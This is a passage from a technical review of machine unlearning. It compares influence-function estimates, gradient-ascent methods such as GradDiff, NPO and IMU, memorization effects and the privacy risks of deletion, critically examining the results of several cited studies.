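To promise accurate estimates for any request of a given size, an operator has to consider the worst possible set of points. Testing every set is impractical. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that, at one microsecond per set, checking all sets of ten out of 100 points would take about 200 days, and checking all sets of eleven would take about four and a half years.

Picking the points with the highest individual influence is fast but misses sets of points that mask each other's influence. Hu and colleagues recommend adding one point at a time and recalculating influence each time, which captures some of these interactions but can still go wrong at the first step. In a five-point example from Konrad and Kuschnig, the best set of three leaves out the point with the largest individual effect, so a search that starts with that point never finds the set.

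For a single regression coefficient, Konrad and Kuschnig found a fast exact method. A set changes the coefficient by more than some value $\eta$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i\in F}x_ie_i-\eta\sum_{i\in R}x_i^2>0.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the left side is a constant plus a score $x_ie_i+\eta x_i^2$ for each removed point, so the best set of size $k$ is the $k$ points with the highest scores. The algorithm starts with $\eta=0$, which ranks the points by ordinary influence. It then sets $\eta$ to the actual change caused by removing the selected set, scores the points again and repeats until the set stops changing. As $\eta$ grows, points with unusual inputs rank higher, because removing them amplifies the effect of removing the others. The method relies on the effect being a ratio of two sums, so it does not extend to a network's parameters as a whole.

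### How the error grows with the forget set

Kleiman and colleagues adapt an earlier statistical result to unlearning. If $F$ contains a small enough fraction of the $N$ training points, the error of the summed influence on the average test loss is at most

$$C\left(\frac{|F|}{N}\right)^2.$$

The effect of removal is usually proportional to $|F|/N$, so the relative error is smaller for smaller forget sets. Removing 10% of the data instead of 1% multiplies the effect by about ten and the error bound by a hundred.

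The theorem requires the training loss to be strictly convex, even after small changes to the points' weights. Throughout a region that contains the retrained parameters, the average curvature must stay above some positive value in every direction and must not change too abruptly. Individual gradients and Hessians must also be bounded. Deep networks do not satisfy the convexity assumption, and even for convex models $C$ can be very large. If the group of ten belonged to a dataset of a million points, the squared fraction would be $10^{-10}$, but summed influence would still remove only 1% of the group's effect. The theorem still holds in this case because, as the flattest direction gets flatter, $C$ grows and a set must be smaller to count as "small enough".

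In their later paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins criticise the same weakness in existing bounds for the Newton step. Researchers often justify the minimum curvature by the penalty on large parameters, but the bounds contain the inverse cube of that curvature, and good models use small penalties. With a typical penalty, the error bound would *increase* with dataset size. Certified unlearning methods add noise to hide the remaining error, so a loose bound makes them add more noise than they need.

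Their own theorem requires sufficient curvature only near the end of the Newton step, and a Hessian that changes slowly along the step. It then guarantees that the retain loss has a local minimum nearby, which is the retrained model if the loss is convex but may not be for a network. To test how tight the theorem is, they analysed logistic regression on Gaussian inputs, with both $k$ and $d$ well below $\sqrt N$. The table gives the typical size of the parameter errors, ignoring constants and logarithms.

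| | Random set of $k$ points | Worst set of $k$ points |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step, distance from retrained model | $kd/N^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/N^2$ |
| Summed influence, distance from Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/N^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/N^2$ |

When $k$ random points are deleted from a model with $d$ parameters, and $k$ is much smaller than $d$, the Newton step is more accurate by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$. For five points and 500 parameters, that factor is 10. For the worst sets of $k$ points, these rates no longer show an advantage once $k$ exceeds $d$, because both errors then grow with $k^2$. Real data could be less favourable because it can contain rare groups, which Gaussian inputs lack.

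### The leverage matrices

The results so far concern the accuracy of an estimate. Zhao and colleagues ask how the deleted points' errors spread into the model's outputs, both for retraining and for unlearning methods that use only gradients. For linear regression, let $X_a$ hold any inputs on which one wants to compare the models. Their leverage matrix, with a factor of $1/N$ absorbed, is

$$K_{aF}=X_a\,H_R^{-1}X_F^\top,$$

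where $H_R$ is the retain set's summed curvature, including the penalty. Using the deleted inputs for $X_a$ gives the *forget self-leverage* $K_{FF}$. Its diagonal measures how distinctive each deleted point is compared with the retain set, and its other entries measure the overlap among deleted points. Using the retained inputs gives the *retain cross-leverage* $K_{RF}$, which measures how far a change aimed at the deleted points carries over to the others.

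The difference between the original and the retrained model's outputs is then

$$X_a\hat\theta-X_a\hat\theta_{-F}=K_{aF}\,e_F.$$

Everything on the right-hand side can be computed without retraining. For the deleted points themselves, the formula gives the retrained model's residuals from the original ones, $e_F^-=(I+K_{FF})\,e_F$. When both copies of the far point are removed, every entry of $K_{FF}$ is 16/4 = 4, so each copy's residual grows from 0.44 to 0.44 × (1 + 4 + 4) = 4. Half of that growth comes from removing the other copy.

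GradDiff, a common unlearning method, minimises the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss. With $\rho=0$ this would be retraining. For any positive $\rho$ it goes too far, and its outputs miss the retrained model's by

$$X_a\hat\theta_{-F}-X_a\theta_{\text{GradDiff}}=\rho\,K_{aF}\,(I-\rho K_{FF})^{-1}e_F^-.$$

The inverse amplifies the error as $\rho$ approaches one over the largest eigenvalue of $K_{FF}$, and beyond that limit the objective has no minimum. For the far point and one ordinary point, the limit is 3/17 (about 0.18). The retrained slope is 1, but GradDiff reaches a slope of 0.63 with $\rho=0.05$, −0.23 with $\rho=0.1$ and −4.33 with $\rho=0.15$. If the forget set were two ordinary points, the limit would be 9, and the slope with $\rho=0.1$ would differ from the retrained slope by only 0.01. A value of $\rho$ that works well for one forget set can therefore produce a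 very inaccurate model for another of the same size.

Zhao and colleagues derive similar formulas for several variants. NPO and SimNPO reduce the ascent on points whose loss is already high, and ProjGD removes the part of the forget gradient that lies along retain gradients. Reweighting and projection change the terms in the formula but do not generally close the gap. For neural networks, the formulas are approximations that hold only near the retrained model.

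#### Tests on images

The researchers trained small networks on 4,000 MNIST digits and deleted either 200 random images or a whole class. They chose $\rho$ for each forget set as 0.3 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the estimated self-leverage. These values varied tenfold among the random sets, but training remained stable on all 330 forget sets. For the deleted images, the table shows the root-mean-square difference from the retrained model's logits, which are the raw scores before they become probabilities.

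| Method | Random images | Whole class |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| NPO | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| SimNPO | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| ProjGD | 0.449 | 0.509 |
| Newton step | 0.455 | 0.728 |

After a class deletion, the first four methods had almost the same forget loss (4.37 to 4.40) and zero accuracy on the deleted class, but their distances from the retrained model differed by a factor of more than fifty. A matching forget loss is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves like a retrained one. The retrained model's residuals on the deleted images increased 4.6-fold from random to class deletion, while the two leverage measures increased only 1.6-fold and 1.3-fold. Class deletion was harder in this test mostly because the retrained model makes large errors on a class that was absent from its training data.

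The Newton step did worst here, although the comparison favoured GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO. The reference model came from 500 steps of the Adam optimiser on the retain loss, starting at the original model. Those three methods also ran 500 Adam steps from the original model, and $\rho$ averaged about 0.001, so they nearly repeated the procedure that produced the reference. The Newton step instead made a single update with approximate curvature.

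A second experiment tested the formulas on MNIST and on a small network that classified CIFAR-10 images from frozen features. For GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, the correlation between predicted and actual logit gaps was 0.89 to 0.98 on the deleted images and 0.72 to 0.97 on retained ones. The predicted sizes of the gaps were less accurate, with relative errors between 25% and 84%. These runs started at the retrained model and moved only slightly from it. In practice, unlearning would start at the original model. When the researchers started GradDiff there, it settled at a different solution in the case they examined, and the correlation fell to about zero.

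#### Tests on a language model

Computing the full matrices for a language model is infeasible, so Zhao and colleagues approximated them for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using about 5.6 million coordinates in place of its 1.2 billion parameters. The data came from TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. The researchers computed a leverage score for each example using only the original model. They then ran three unlearning methods, GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, and compared the loss on each example after unlearning with the loss from a model trained without the forget set.

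The scores had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49 with these differences on retained examples. On forgotten examples the correlations were 0.14 to 0.29, except that NPO showed no correlation on the smaller forget set. Ranking the examples by their loss or gradient size worked about as well, and the scores did not predict the size of the differences. At this scale, leverage is a rough guide to which examples unlearning will disturb.

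### Similar points that stay in the data

When only some points are removed, those that remain also reduce the effect of the removal. Deleting one of the two copies of the far point raises the point's residual from 0.44 to 0.8, while deleting both raises it to 4.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested what happens when image and language models unlearn target samples but similar samples stay in the training data. They built three image datasets with slightly altered versions of each target image, and one question-and-answer dataset with paraphrases. For images, they tried to reconstruct the target from the model before and after unlearning and compared the pixels. For text, they asked the deleted question and measured how much the answer overlapped with the original. Most methods left recoverable traces of the target, and even retraining image models from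 scratch did not fully remove them. The language models could still answer related questions that were not in the training data. Training the models to be robust to small perturbations improved the results.

Xu and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods, including retraining, often fail to meet the original definition of unlearning, which requires removing a sample's influence as well as the sample. Whether retraining fails arguably depends on where the similar samples in the retain set came from. If they arose independently of the target, a model that had never seen the target would have learned the same content from them, so retraining gives the right result. If they are edited copies or paraphrases of the target, they would not exist without it, and keeping them preserves information that the deletion was supposed to remove. An operator may not be able to tell which is the case from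 the training data alone. Adding the similar samples to the forget set avoids the problem, but it creates the kind of group for which summed influence is least accurate.

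## Are the most influential points the hardest to remove?

In the five-point regression, deleting the far point changes the slope nineteen times as much as deleting an ordinary point, yet one Newton step gives the exact result in both cases. A point can therefore have a large influence on the model and still be easy to remove. Deep networks have no such exact step, and researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about which points are hard to remove from them, largely because they measure difficulty differently.

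### Memorized and entangled forget sets

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by memorization score, the accuracy on an image that a model loses when training omits it. They built three forget sets of 3,000 images each, with the lowest scores, the scores nearest 0.5 and the highest scores. They then unlearned each set from a ResNet-18 and compared the result with a retrained model:

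$$\text{score}=(1-\Delta_F)(1-\Delta_R)(1-\Delta_T),$$

where $\Delta_F$, $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_T$ are the absolute differences in accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and the test set. A perfect match scores 1.

They also varied *entanglement*, how much the forget and retain sets overlap in the network's internal features. Their measure divides the spread within the two sets by the distance between the sets' averages. To vary it, they ranked the images by distance from the average of all features and took 3,000 from different parts of the ranking. The most distant images formed the least entangled set.

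Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set, and L1-sparse adds a penalty that pushes many parameters to zero. NegGrad uses only gradient ascent, and NegGrad+ combines it with training on the retain set. Influence unlearning applies the influence function with an approximate inverse Hessian. Random-label trains the network on the forget images with random labels, and SalUn does the same but changes only the parameters that respond most to the forget set.

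| Method | Low memorization | Medium memorization | High memorization | Low entanglement | Medium entanglement | High entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.759 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.908 |
| L1-sparse | 0.914 | 0.816 | 0.629 | 0.945 | 0.926 | 0.836 |
| NegGrad | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.766 |
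| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.941 | 0.920 | 0.800 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.986 | 0.738 | 0.381 | 0.928 | 0.890 | 0.744 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.783 | 0.656 | 0.618 |
| Random-label | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 | 0.767 | 0.663 | 0.443 |

Most methods score worst on the most memorized images, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that memorization makes unlearning harder. Part of this result follows from the definition of memorization. Retraining barely changes predictions on images with low memorization scores, so the untouched model already scores 0.988 on them, and no method scores higher. On the most memorized images, the untouched model scores 0.231. All seven methods close a larger share of the gap between the untouched model's score and 1 on these images than on the medium set. Fine-tuning, for example, closes about 69% of the gap on the most memorized images and 58%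 on the medium set. The most memorized images therefore have the largest remaining errors because the untouched model's predictions on them are furthest from the retrained model's, not because those predictions are harder to change.

SalUn and Random-label show the opposite pattern. A retrained model misclassifies most highly memorized images, so teaching the network wrong labels for them brings it closer to the retrained model. The retrained model still classifies typical images correctly, so wrong labels make the network forget them too strongly.

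Influence unlearning did little where it was most needed, improving on the untouched model by only 0.015 on the medium set and 0.150 on the most memorized set. After the deletion of the most memorized images, it brought the model's accuracy closer to the retrained model's but made its individual predictions less similar. The untouched model disagreed with the retrained model on 7.3% of examples, while the model produced by influence unlearning disagreed on 18.5%.

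The evidence on entanglement is harder to interpret because the more entangled sets also contained more memorized images. The average memorization score rose from 0.084 in the least entangled set to 0.390 in the most entangled one, which may explain why the untouched model's score fell too. But the rise in memorization cannot explain the results for SalUn and Random-label, which do better on highly memorized images and still got worse as entanglement rose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a wrong label for one image also changes the predictions for retained images with similar features.

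### Splitting the forget set

A real deletion request probably mixes typical and memorized examples, so no single method will suit all of it. The same researchers therefore propose the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm (RUM):

1. Split the forget set into subsets whose members have similar memorization scores.
2. Choose an unlearning method for each subset and an order for the subsets.
3. Unlearn the subsets one after another, treating those still waiting as part of the retain set.

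They tested it on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 each with low, medium and high memorization scores. As a control, they unlearned three random subsets in turn. The table shows the same accuracy metric as before, for runs where a single method unlearns every subset in order from low to high memorization.

| Method | Whole set at once | Three random subsets | Three subsets by memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
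| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

Splitting at random lowered every score, so the gain comes from grouping similar images. Choosing a different method for each subset raised the score further, to 0.965. The best combination did nothing to the least memorized images, used fine-tuning for the moderately memorized ones, and used SalUn for the most memorized. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was best for every subset, and splitting by memorization raised its score from 0.861 to 0.921.

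The order of the subsets affects privacy even when the accuracy score hardly changes. When SalUn started with the least memorized images, it forgot them too strongly, but the later steps restored much of the lost accuracy. The result of a membership inference attack then differed from the retrained model's by 0.031, compared with 0.221 when the order was reversed.

These results probably overstate what an operator could achieve. The researchers adjusted the settings at each step until the accuracies matched those of a model retrained from scratch, and an operator would not have that model. They also built the forget set from three narrow bands of memorization scores, so it split more cleanly than an ordinary request would. Computing memorization scores requires thousands of trained models, but the researchers found that the network's confidence in the correct label, averaged over all training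 epochs, was a good substitute. Its rank correlation with the memorization score was −0.80 on CIFAR-10 and −0.91 on CIFAR-100, and RUM improved about as much when it used this confidence instead.

### Worst-case forget sets

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, searched directly for the forget set that is hardest to remove, and found typical images instead of memorized ones. They give each training point a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the point is in the forget set and 0 if not. Let $\theta_u(w)$ be the model after unlearning that set. For a forget set of fixed size, the search minimises

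$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(z_i,\theta_u(w)\big)+\gamma\sum_i w_i^2,$$

so it looks for points that the model still fits well after someone has tried to remove them. The second term keeps the optimisation stable once the weights can take values between 0 and 1.

Changing the weights also changes the unlearned model, and differentiating through that dependence would normally take a lot of computation. Fan and colleagues avoid this computation by unlearning with steps that use only the sign of each gradient entry. A tiny change in the weights almost never flips a sign, so the derivative of the unlearned model with respect to the weights is zero. This leaves a simple loop that unlearns the current set, shifts weight towards the points with the lowest loss, and repeats about 20 times.

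A ResNet-18 retrained without the selected tenth of CIFAR-10 classified every deleted image correctly, whereas one retrained without a random tenth misclassified 5.28% of its deleted images. A membership inference attack labelled none of the selected images as unseen, although the model had never trained on them. Test accuracy was also slightly higher than after the random deletion (94.66% against 94.38%). On CIFAR-100, models trained without the selected 5% or 10% even outperformed a model trained on all the data. In a dataset of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the search picked many blond women, a common and easily learned group.

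Zhao and colleagues found that points of this kind needed no unlearning. "Worst-case" here means that retraining leaves no visible sign of forgetting. It does not mean furthest from the retrained model, as the approximate methods' scores confirm. Fan and colleagues averaged each method's differences from retraining over three accuracies and an attack score. For CF-k, which continues training only the last few layers, the average difference fell from 4.36 percentage points on random sets to 0.08 on the worst-case sets. CF-k hardly changes the model, which is nearly correct for these images.

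The same test also detects methods that change the model too much. SalUn's average difference from retraining rose from 1.89 points to 24.51, mostly because the attack labelled 96% of the forgotten images as unseen, compared with 0% for the retrained model. SalUn would look almost perfect under a test that only rewarded labelling a high share of forgotten images as unseen. Two other relabelling methods also lost about 20 points of test accuracy.

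Fan and colleagues suggest reconsidering whether retraining should be called exact unlearning, since it fails to forget these images. Xu and colleagues raised the same doubt about similar samples, and the same answer applies if the remaining images arose independently.

### Why some forget sets resist gradient ascent

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, give a theoretical reason why typical examples might resist removal. They study a method that descends on the retain loss and ascends on the forget loss at the same time, and ask whether it ever leaves the minimum that training reached. Let $\delta_k$ be the distance and direction from that minimum after $k$ steps. Near the minimum,

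$$\delta_{k+1}=\big[I-\eta(1-\alpha)H_{R,k}+\eta\alpha H_{F,k}\big]\,\delta_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\alpha$ is the weight on forgetting, and $H_{R,k}$ and $H_{F,k}$ are the Hessians of the retain and forget examples in a random batch. The retain examples pull the parameters back to the minimum, and the forget examples push them away. In this theory, unlearning succeeds if the expected squared distance grows without limit.

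The outcome depends on *coherence*, which measures how much the examples curve the loss in the same directions. If each of $n$ examples curves the loss in a single direction, all equally strongly, coherence ranges from 1 (when the directions are all perpendicular) to $n$ (when they are all the same). When coherence is high, different batches produce similar updates, and the retain set's effect on the parameters largely cancels the forget set's. When it is low, the update depends heavily on which examples are in the batch, and the resulting fluctuations can build up until the parameters escape. Chang and Khanna prove that the curvature needed to guarantee an escape rises in proportion to coherence.

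They argue that memorization lowers coherence. In their model of the data, every example combines a shared signal with its own random noise. The examples' curvatures align when a network learns the signal and are nearly perpendicular when it memorizes the noise. Their proof of this link is weaker than their proof of the escape condition, because it compares upper bounds on coherence instead of coherence itself, and the bounds for very strong and very weak signals differ by at most a factor of two.

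The experiments are consistent with this. The researchers trained small networks on 50 synthetic examples and then unlearned half of them. The forget loss rose most when the network had memorized noise. They also added random noise to CIFAR-10 images to make a ResNet-18 memorize more. After 450 unlearning steps, the average forget loss was 2.50 with the least noise and 5.58 with the most, although the standard deviations were around 2. This test compares models that memorize to different degrees, rather than memorized and typical points within one model.

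Chang and Khanna's claim that "the more you memorize, the easier you forget" and Zhao and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding rest on different definitions of success. Chang and Khanna measure whether the model leaves the old minimum, while Zhao and colleagues measure how close it comes to the retrained model. An unlearning run that moves away from the old minimum without limit will go past the retrained model. Memorized examples can start furthest from the retrained model's behavior and also move most readily, which fits the larger share of the gap that every method closed on them. Typical examples are hard to make a model forget, but a model retrained without them would still predict them well.

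The theory also has little bearing on influence-based updates, because it assumes that every example's gradient is zero at the minimum. With zero gradients, the influence function predicts no change from any deletion.

### Removing exposed points exposes others

Memorized points also tend to be the most exposed to privacy attacks, according to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested whether removing such points makes a model safe for everyone else. They used retraining, so errors in approximate unlearning could not affect the results. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how often a membership inference attack was right about each image. Then they deleted the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the procedure on the remaining 45,000.

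At a threshold where the attack wrongly identified only 0.01% of unseen images as training images, it caught 1.5% of the training images in the full dataset. If the 45,000 remaining images had stayed as safe as they were, that figure would have fallen to 0.1%. It fell only to 0.6%, because some images that had been safe were now exposed.

The researchers ruled out several explanations. Two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical exposure scores, so noise was not the cause. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller dataset was not the cause either. The researchers also tested whether the deletion had freed capacity for memorizing other images. Adding 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 should have filled any freed capacity, but it did not protect the remaining images.

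The effect is mostly local. For ten images that became much more exposed, the attack's advantage over guessing rose from 0.42 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Deleting only the 25 images that most affected each one produced more than half of that rise. For ten random images, deleting the 25 most relevant neighbours raised it only from 0.34 to 0.42. Similarly, in the regression with two copies of the far point, deleting one copy raises the other's leverage from 0.44 to 0.8.

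A point's influence therefore depends partly on the other points in the dataset, so a score computed before one deletion may be wrong after it. Honouring one person's deletion request can also make another person easier to identify. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack in which someone gets selected points unlearned to expose a chosen target.

### Skipping the points with little influence

An operator might save time by skipping forget points that a retrained model would treat just as the current model does. RUM already does this for the least memorized images. Kleiman and colleagues turn it into a general procedure that estimates the influence of every training point, drops the lowest-scoring points from both the forget set and the retain set, and runs any existing unlearning method on the rest. The model keeps whatever it learned from the skipped forget points.

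To find out how many points they could skip, the researchers retrained models without the lowest-scoring points and measured accuracy on those points. Self-influence scores from LESS, a gradient-similarity method, worked best. With these, they could leave out about 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and about 8,000 examples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, with negligible loss of accuracy. They recommend starting with the lowest-scoring 4% of a dataset and increasing the share while checking the results.

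The choice of estimator strongly affects which points count as negligible. For CIFAR-100, the researchers compared the 14,000 points scored lowest by LESS with the 14,000 scored lowest by a Hessian-based estimate. Of the points on either list, 21% were on both, compared with 13% when the LESS list was paired with a random one. Two operators with the same model and request could therefore skip data from largely different sets of people.

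#### Time saved and time spent

The reduction in running time of up to about 50% comes mainly from dropping half of the retain set. The winning method from a 2023 unlearning competition took 60.7 seconds on CIFAR-10. Skipping the 60% of forget points with the lowest influence cut this by 12%, to 53.6 seconds. Dropping half of the retain set as well cut it to 29.6 seconds. The second reduction is useful, but it comes from fine-tuning on less data and does not depend on any forget point being unimportant.

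When the researchers trimmed only the forget set, the time fell by 14% for whole CIFAR-10 classes and by 3.5% for subclasses of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes stayed at 0% even when they skipped 60% of each class, so unlearning the other 40% was enough to remove the whole class. On Yahoo Answers, a text dataset with 1.4 million training examples, skipping the lowest 7% cut the time by about 2%.

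Scoring the points can take far more time than it saves. The slowest method, a Hessian-based estimate of each training point's effect on test examples, took about 25,500 seconds (seven hours) for CIFAR-10 on one H100 processor. At 31 seconds saved per request, an operator would need about 820 requests to recover that time, or about 3,600 if they trimmed only the forget set. For comparison, Carlini and colleagues trained each of their CIFAR-10 models in 16 seconds of processor time, using an efficient training program and half the data.

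Kleiman and colleagues also tried a score that marks points whose gradients become small early in training and stay small. It adds almost no computation if the operator records the gradients during training, but it is unavailable for a model that someone else trained without keeping them. It was better at identifying negligible points than the estimates based on test examples, but worse than the self-influence estimates. All of these scores would need updating, because each deletion can change the influence of the remaining points.

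#### Does skipping weaken privacy?

Kleiman and colleagues tested privacy with six membership inference attacks, which try to distinguish forget points from test points. On CIFAR-10, an attack based on the loss was right 50.9% of the time after full unlearning and 50.7% after unlearning with 60% of the forget points skipped. Most other differences were also within the margin of error. On CIFAR-100, five of the six attacks did slightly better, by up to two percentage points, after skipping 3% of the forget points.

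The results are less reassuring under a stronger attack, which combined all the measurements in a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.4% after full unlearning and 96.0% with skipping. Skipping did not make the attack more accurate, but only because the attack already succeeded almost every time. Without the attack's accuracy on a retrained model, it is unclear whether the forget points were still exposed or the attack detected some other difference between the two groups.

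An average can also hide a few exposed people. Suppose an attack identifies ten out of 1,000 forgotten people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. Its accuracy is 50.5%, which most of these tests could not distinguish from guessing. The researchers also tested each example separately, comparing the outputs of 20 unlearned models with those of 20 retrained models and taking the most successful attack on each example. Skipping made no clear difference in this test either, but the test combines the examples into one score, so it could also miss a few people.

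The skipped points should be the least exposed ones, so this objection matters mainly when their scores are wrong. Groups are the obvious danger. Kleiman and colleagues warn that duplicates may each have little influence but matter a lot together. In the two-group model with ten points in the second group, each point's score is so low that an operator might skip all ten. If the ten points were one person's photographs, the procedure could ignore the whole request. Scoring the request as a group would be safer, but adding up the individual scores badly underestimates the group's effect.

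Low influence may also be the wrong criterion for deciding whether to honour a deletion request. An operator who only has to produce a model that behaves like a retrained one can skip a point that changes nothing, but a duty to stop using a person's data might apply however little that data affects the model. Carlini and colleagues give a practical reason for caution even under the first duty, because a point that is safe from attack today may become exposed when other people's data is deleted. The operator would have to keep checking skipped points after later deletions, which requires keeping a copy of the data that the person asked to have erased.

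## Should unlearning effort follow estimated influence?

Skipping a forget point gives it a weight of zero, while every other point keeps full weight. Fan and colleagues (not the group that wrote *Challenging Forgets*) use graded weights instead. Their method, Influence-guided Machine Unlearning (IMU), is a form of gradient ascent that gives more weight to points with higher estimated influence. IMU needs only the forget set, so it suits an operator who no longer has the rest of the training data.

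### How IMU sets the weights

IMU divides a network into a feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, and a linear classifier on top. If the features stay fixed, the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters, and the classifier's Hessian is far smaller than the whole network's. The method has five steps:

1. For each forget point $i$, compute the gradient $g_i$ of its loss with respect to the classifier's parameters. Also compute the average gradient $\bar g$ and the average Hessian $H_c$ over the forget set.
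2. Score each point by its estimated influence on the forget loss, $s_i=\bar g^\top H_c^{-1}g_i$.
3. Keep the points with positive scores, which are those that lowered the forget loss when the model trained on them.
4. Compress the scores with a square root and normalise them, so that $w_i=\sqrt{s_i}\,/\sum_j\sqrt{s_j}$.
5. Run gradient ascent on the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i,\theta)$, changing only the classifier.

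The square root keeps a few extreme scores from taking nearly all the weight. Three points with scores of 100, 4 and 1 would otherwise have weights of 95%, 4% and 1%. After the square root, they have 77%, 15% and 8%. Fan and colleagues compress the scores because the true scores vary widely and because a very high score may be an estimation error.

In the five-point regression, suppose the forget set is the far point and one ordinary point. Their gradients have opposite signs, and the far point's is four times as large, so the scores are 0.45 and −0.11. IMU drops the ordinary point and ascends on the far point alone. This lowers the slope from 1.8 towards the retrained value of 1, but the weights don't determine when to stop, so the slope would keep falling past 1.

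It isn't obvious that the weights should follow influence. The Newton step weights every forget point's gradient equally, and influential points still move the model more because their gradients are larger or point in flatter directions. IMU multiplies those gradients by influence a second time. This might partly make up for the curvature that gradient ascent omits, but a weight only rescales a point's gradient and cannot turn it towards directions in which the retain loss is flatter. Zhao and colleagues also found that the output gap of a simplified IMU depends on raw similarities between inputs instead of the retain set's curvature. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the weights help.

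### Deleting a whole class

Fan and colleagues deleted each CIFAR-10 class in turn from a ResNet-18. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the ten classes. Influence unlearning was the only approximate method in the table with access to the retain set.

| Method | Forgotten class | Retained images | Test images | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.00 | 99.98 | 94.41 | – |
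| IMU | 0.02 | 97.68 | 91.67 | 99 |
| NPO | 0.20 | 91.63 | 85.84 | 39 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.56 | 84.04 | 79.33 | 55 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.48 | 75.89 | 72.43 | 29 |

All four methods removed the class, but IMU damaged the other classes much less. Its results also varied less between classes, with a standard deviation in test accuracy of about one point, compared with six or more for the other three methods.

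The advantage was smaller when the retain set contained images closely related to the deleted ones. In CIFAR-100, each of 20 superclasses contains five subclasses, such as boys among people. After one subclass was deleted, average test accuracy was 63.75% for IMU, 61.85% for influence unlearning and 74.05% for a retrained model. Fan and colleagues also deleted one of the 751 people in a dataset for recognising pedestrians across cameras. When they tested the network on people it had never seen, its mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks matching photographs, fell from 68.50 to 55.85. That was the best result of any method tested, but losing one person out of 751 should hardly affect a retrained model.

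#### The top 5%

The most striking evidence for following influence comes from an experiment in which IMU used only the highest-scoring images in each CIFAR-10 class. With the top 5%, or 250 images, accuracy on the whole class still fell to 0%. Using these images instead of the whole class also raised test accuracy from 91.22% to 93.78% and accuracy on the retained images from 97.93% to 99.79%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the most influential 5% are enough to induce forgetting.

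That conclusion needs a control in which a random 5% replaces the top 5%, and the experiment has none. Any 250 truck images might work as well, because the classifier has a single set of weights for trucks, so lowering the truck score on some images lowers it on all images with similar features. Kleiman and colleagues did include a random control when they tested the opposite end of the ranking. They retrained one CIFAR-10 model without its lowest-influence images and another without random images. The first model classified its removed images better than the second classified its own. This suggests that influence scores identify the images a retrained model would classify well without training on them. But it doesn't show that ascent on the highest-scoring images removes a class better than ascent on random ones.

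#### Influence weights or frozen features?

Unlike ordinary gradient ascent, IMU weights the points by influence and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. Fan and colleagues' tests suggest that the second difference matters a great deal. Test accuracy was 92.84% when IMU changed only the classifier, but 61.62% when it changed every layer. With every layer changing, IMU did worse than plain gradient ascent did in the main comparison.

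They also compared different sources for the weights:

| Weights based on | Forgotten class | Retained images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient ascent) | 0.48 | 75.89 | 72.43 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.93 | 91.66 | 83.16 |
| Loss | 0.02 | 94.43 | 87.34 |
| Influence | 0.02 | 98.62 | 92.89 |

Fan and colleagues describe the other settings as identical to IMU's. But the first row repeats the gradient-ascent results from the main comparison, down to the running time, so it may come from a run that was free to change the features. If so, the effects of weighting and of freezing the features cannot be separated using the table. The 5.5-point gap between weighting by influence and weighting by loss is better evidence that influence helps, since the two use the same procedure with different weights. Fan and colleagues explain the gap by noting that loss and gradient size describe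 a point in isolation, while influence also depends on the other points.

Other details of the weights made little difference. Without compressing the scores, the model still classified 3.18% of the forgotten class correctly, compared with 2.13% with the square root. Test accuracy was nearly the same (92.80% against 92.85%). Two other compression methods gave results in between or about equal. So extreme scores were not a serious problem here, although they could be in a forget set with more varied images.

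Recomputing the weights in every epoch took about four times as long and improved nothing. Fan and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness. They also found that the recomputed weights soon become similar to one another as the model forgets the class. If nearly equal weights work as well as the original uneven ones after the first epochs, the exact weights may not matter much for deleting a class.

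### What the scores have been checked against

Fan and colleagues justify scoring training points at the classifier by reporting a rank correlation of 0.992 between two influence estimates. This correlation does not show how either estimate relates to retraining. Close agreement between estimates is weak evidence of accuracy, because both can share the same error. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates can closely match the proximal Bregman response and still fail to predict retraining.

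Their theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. It bounds the difference between a classifier-level estimate and one for the whole network. Let the subscripts $e$ and $c$ stand for the feature extractor and the classifier. For a point $z$ and forget loss $L_F$, the error is of the order of

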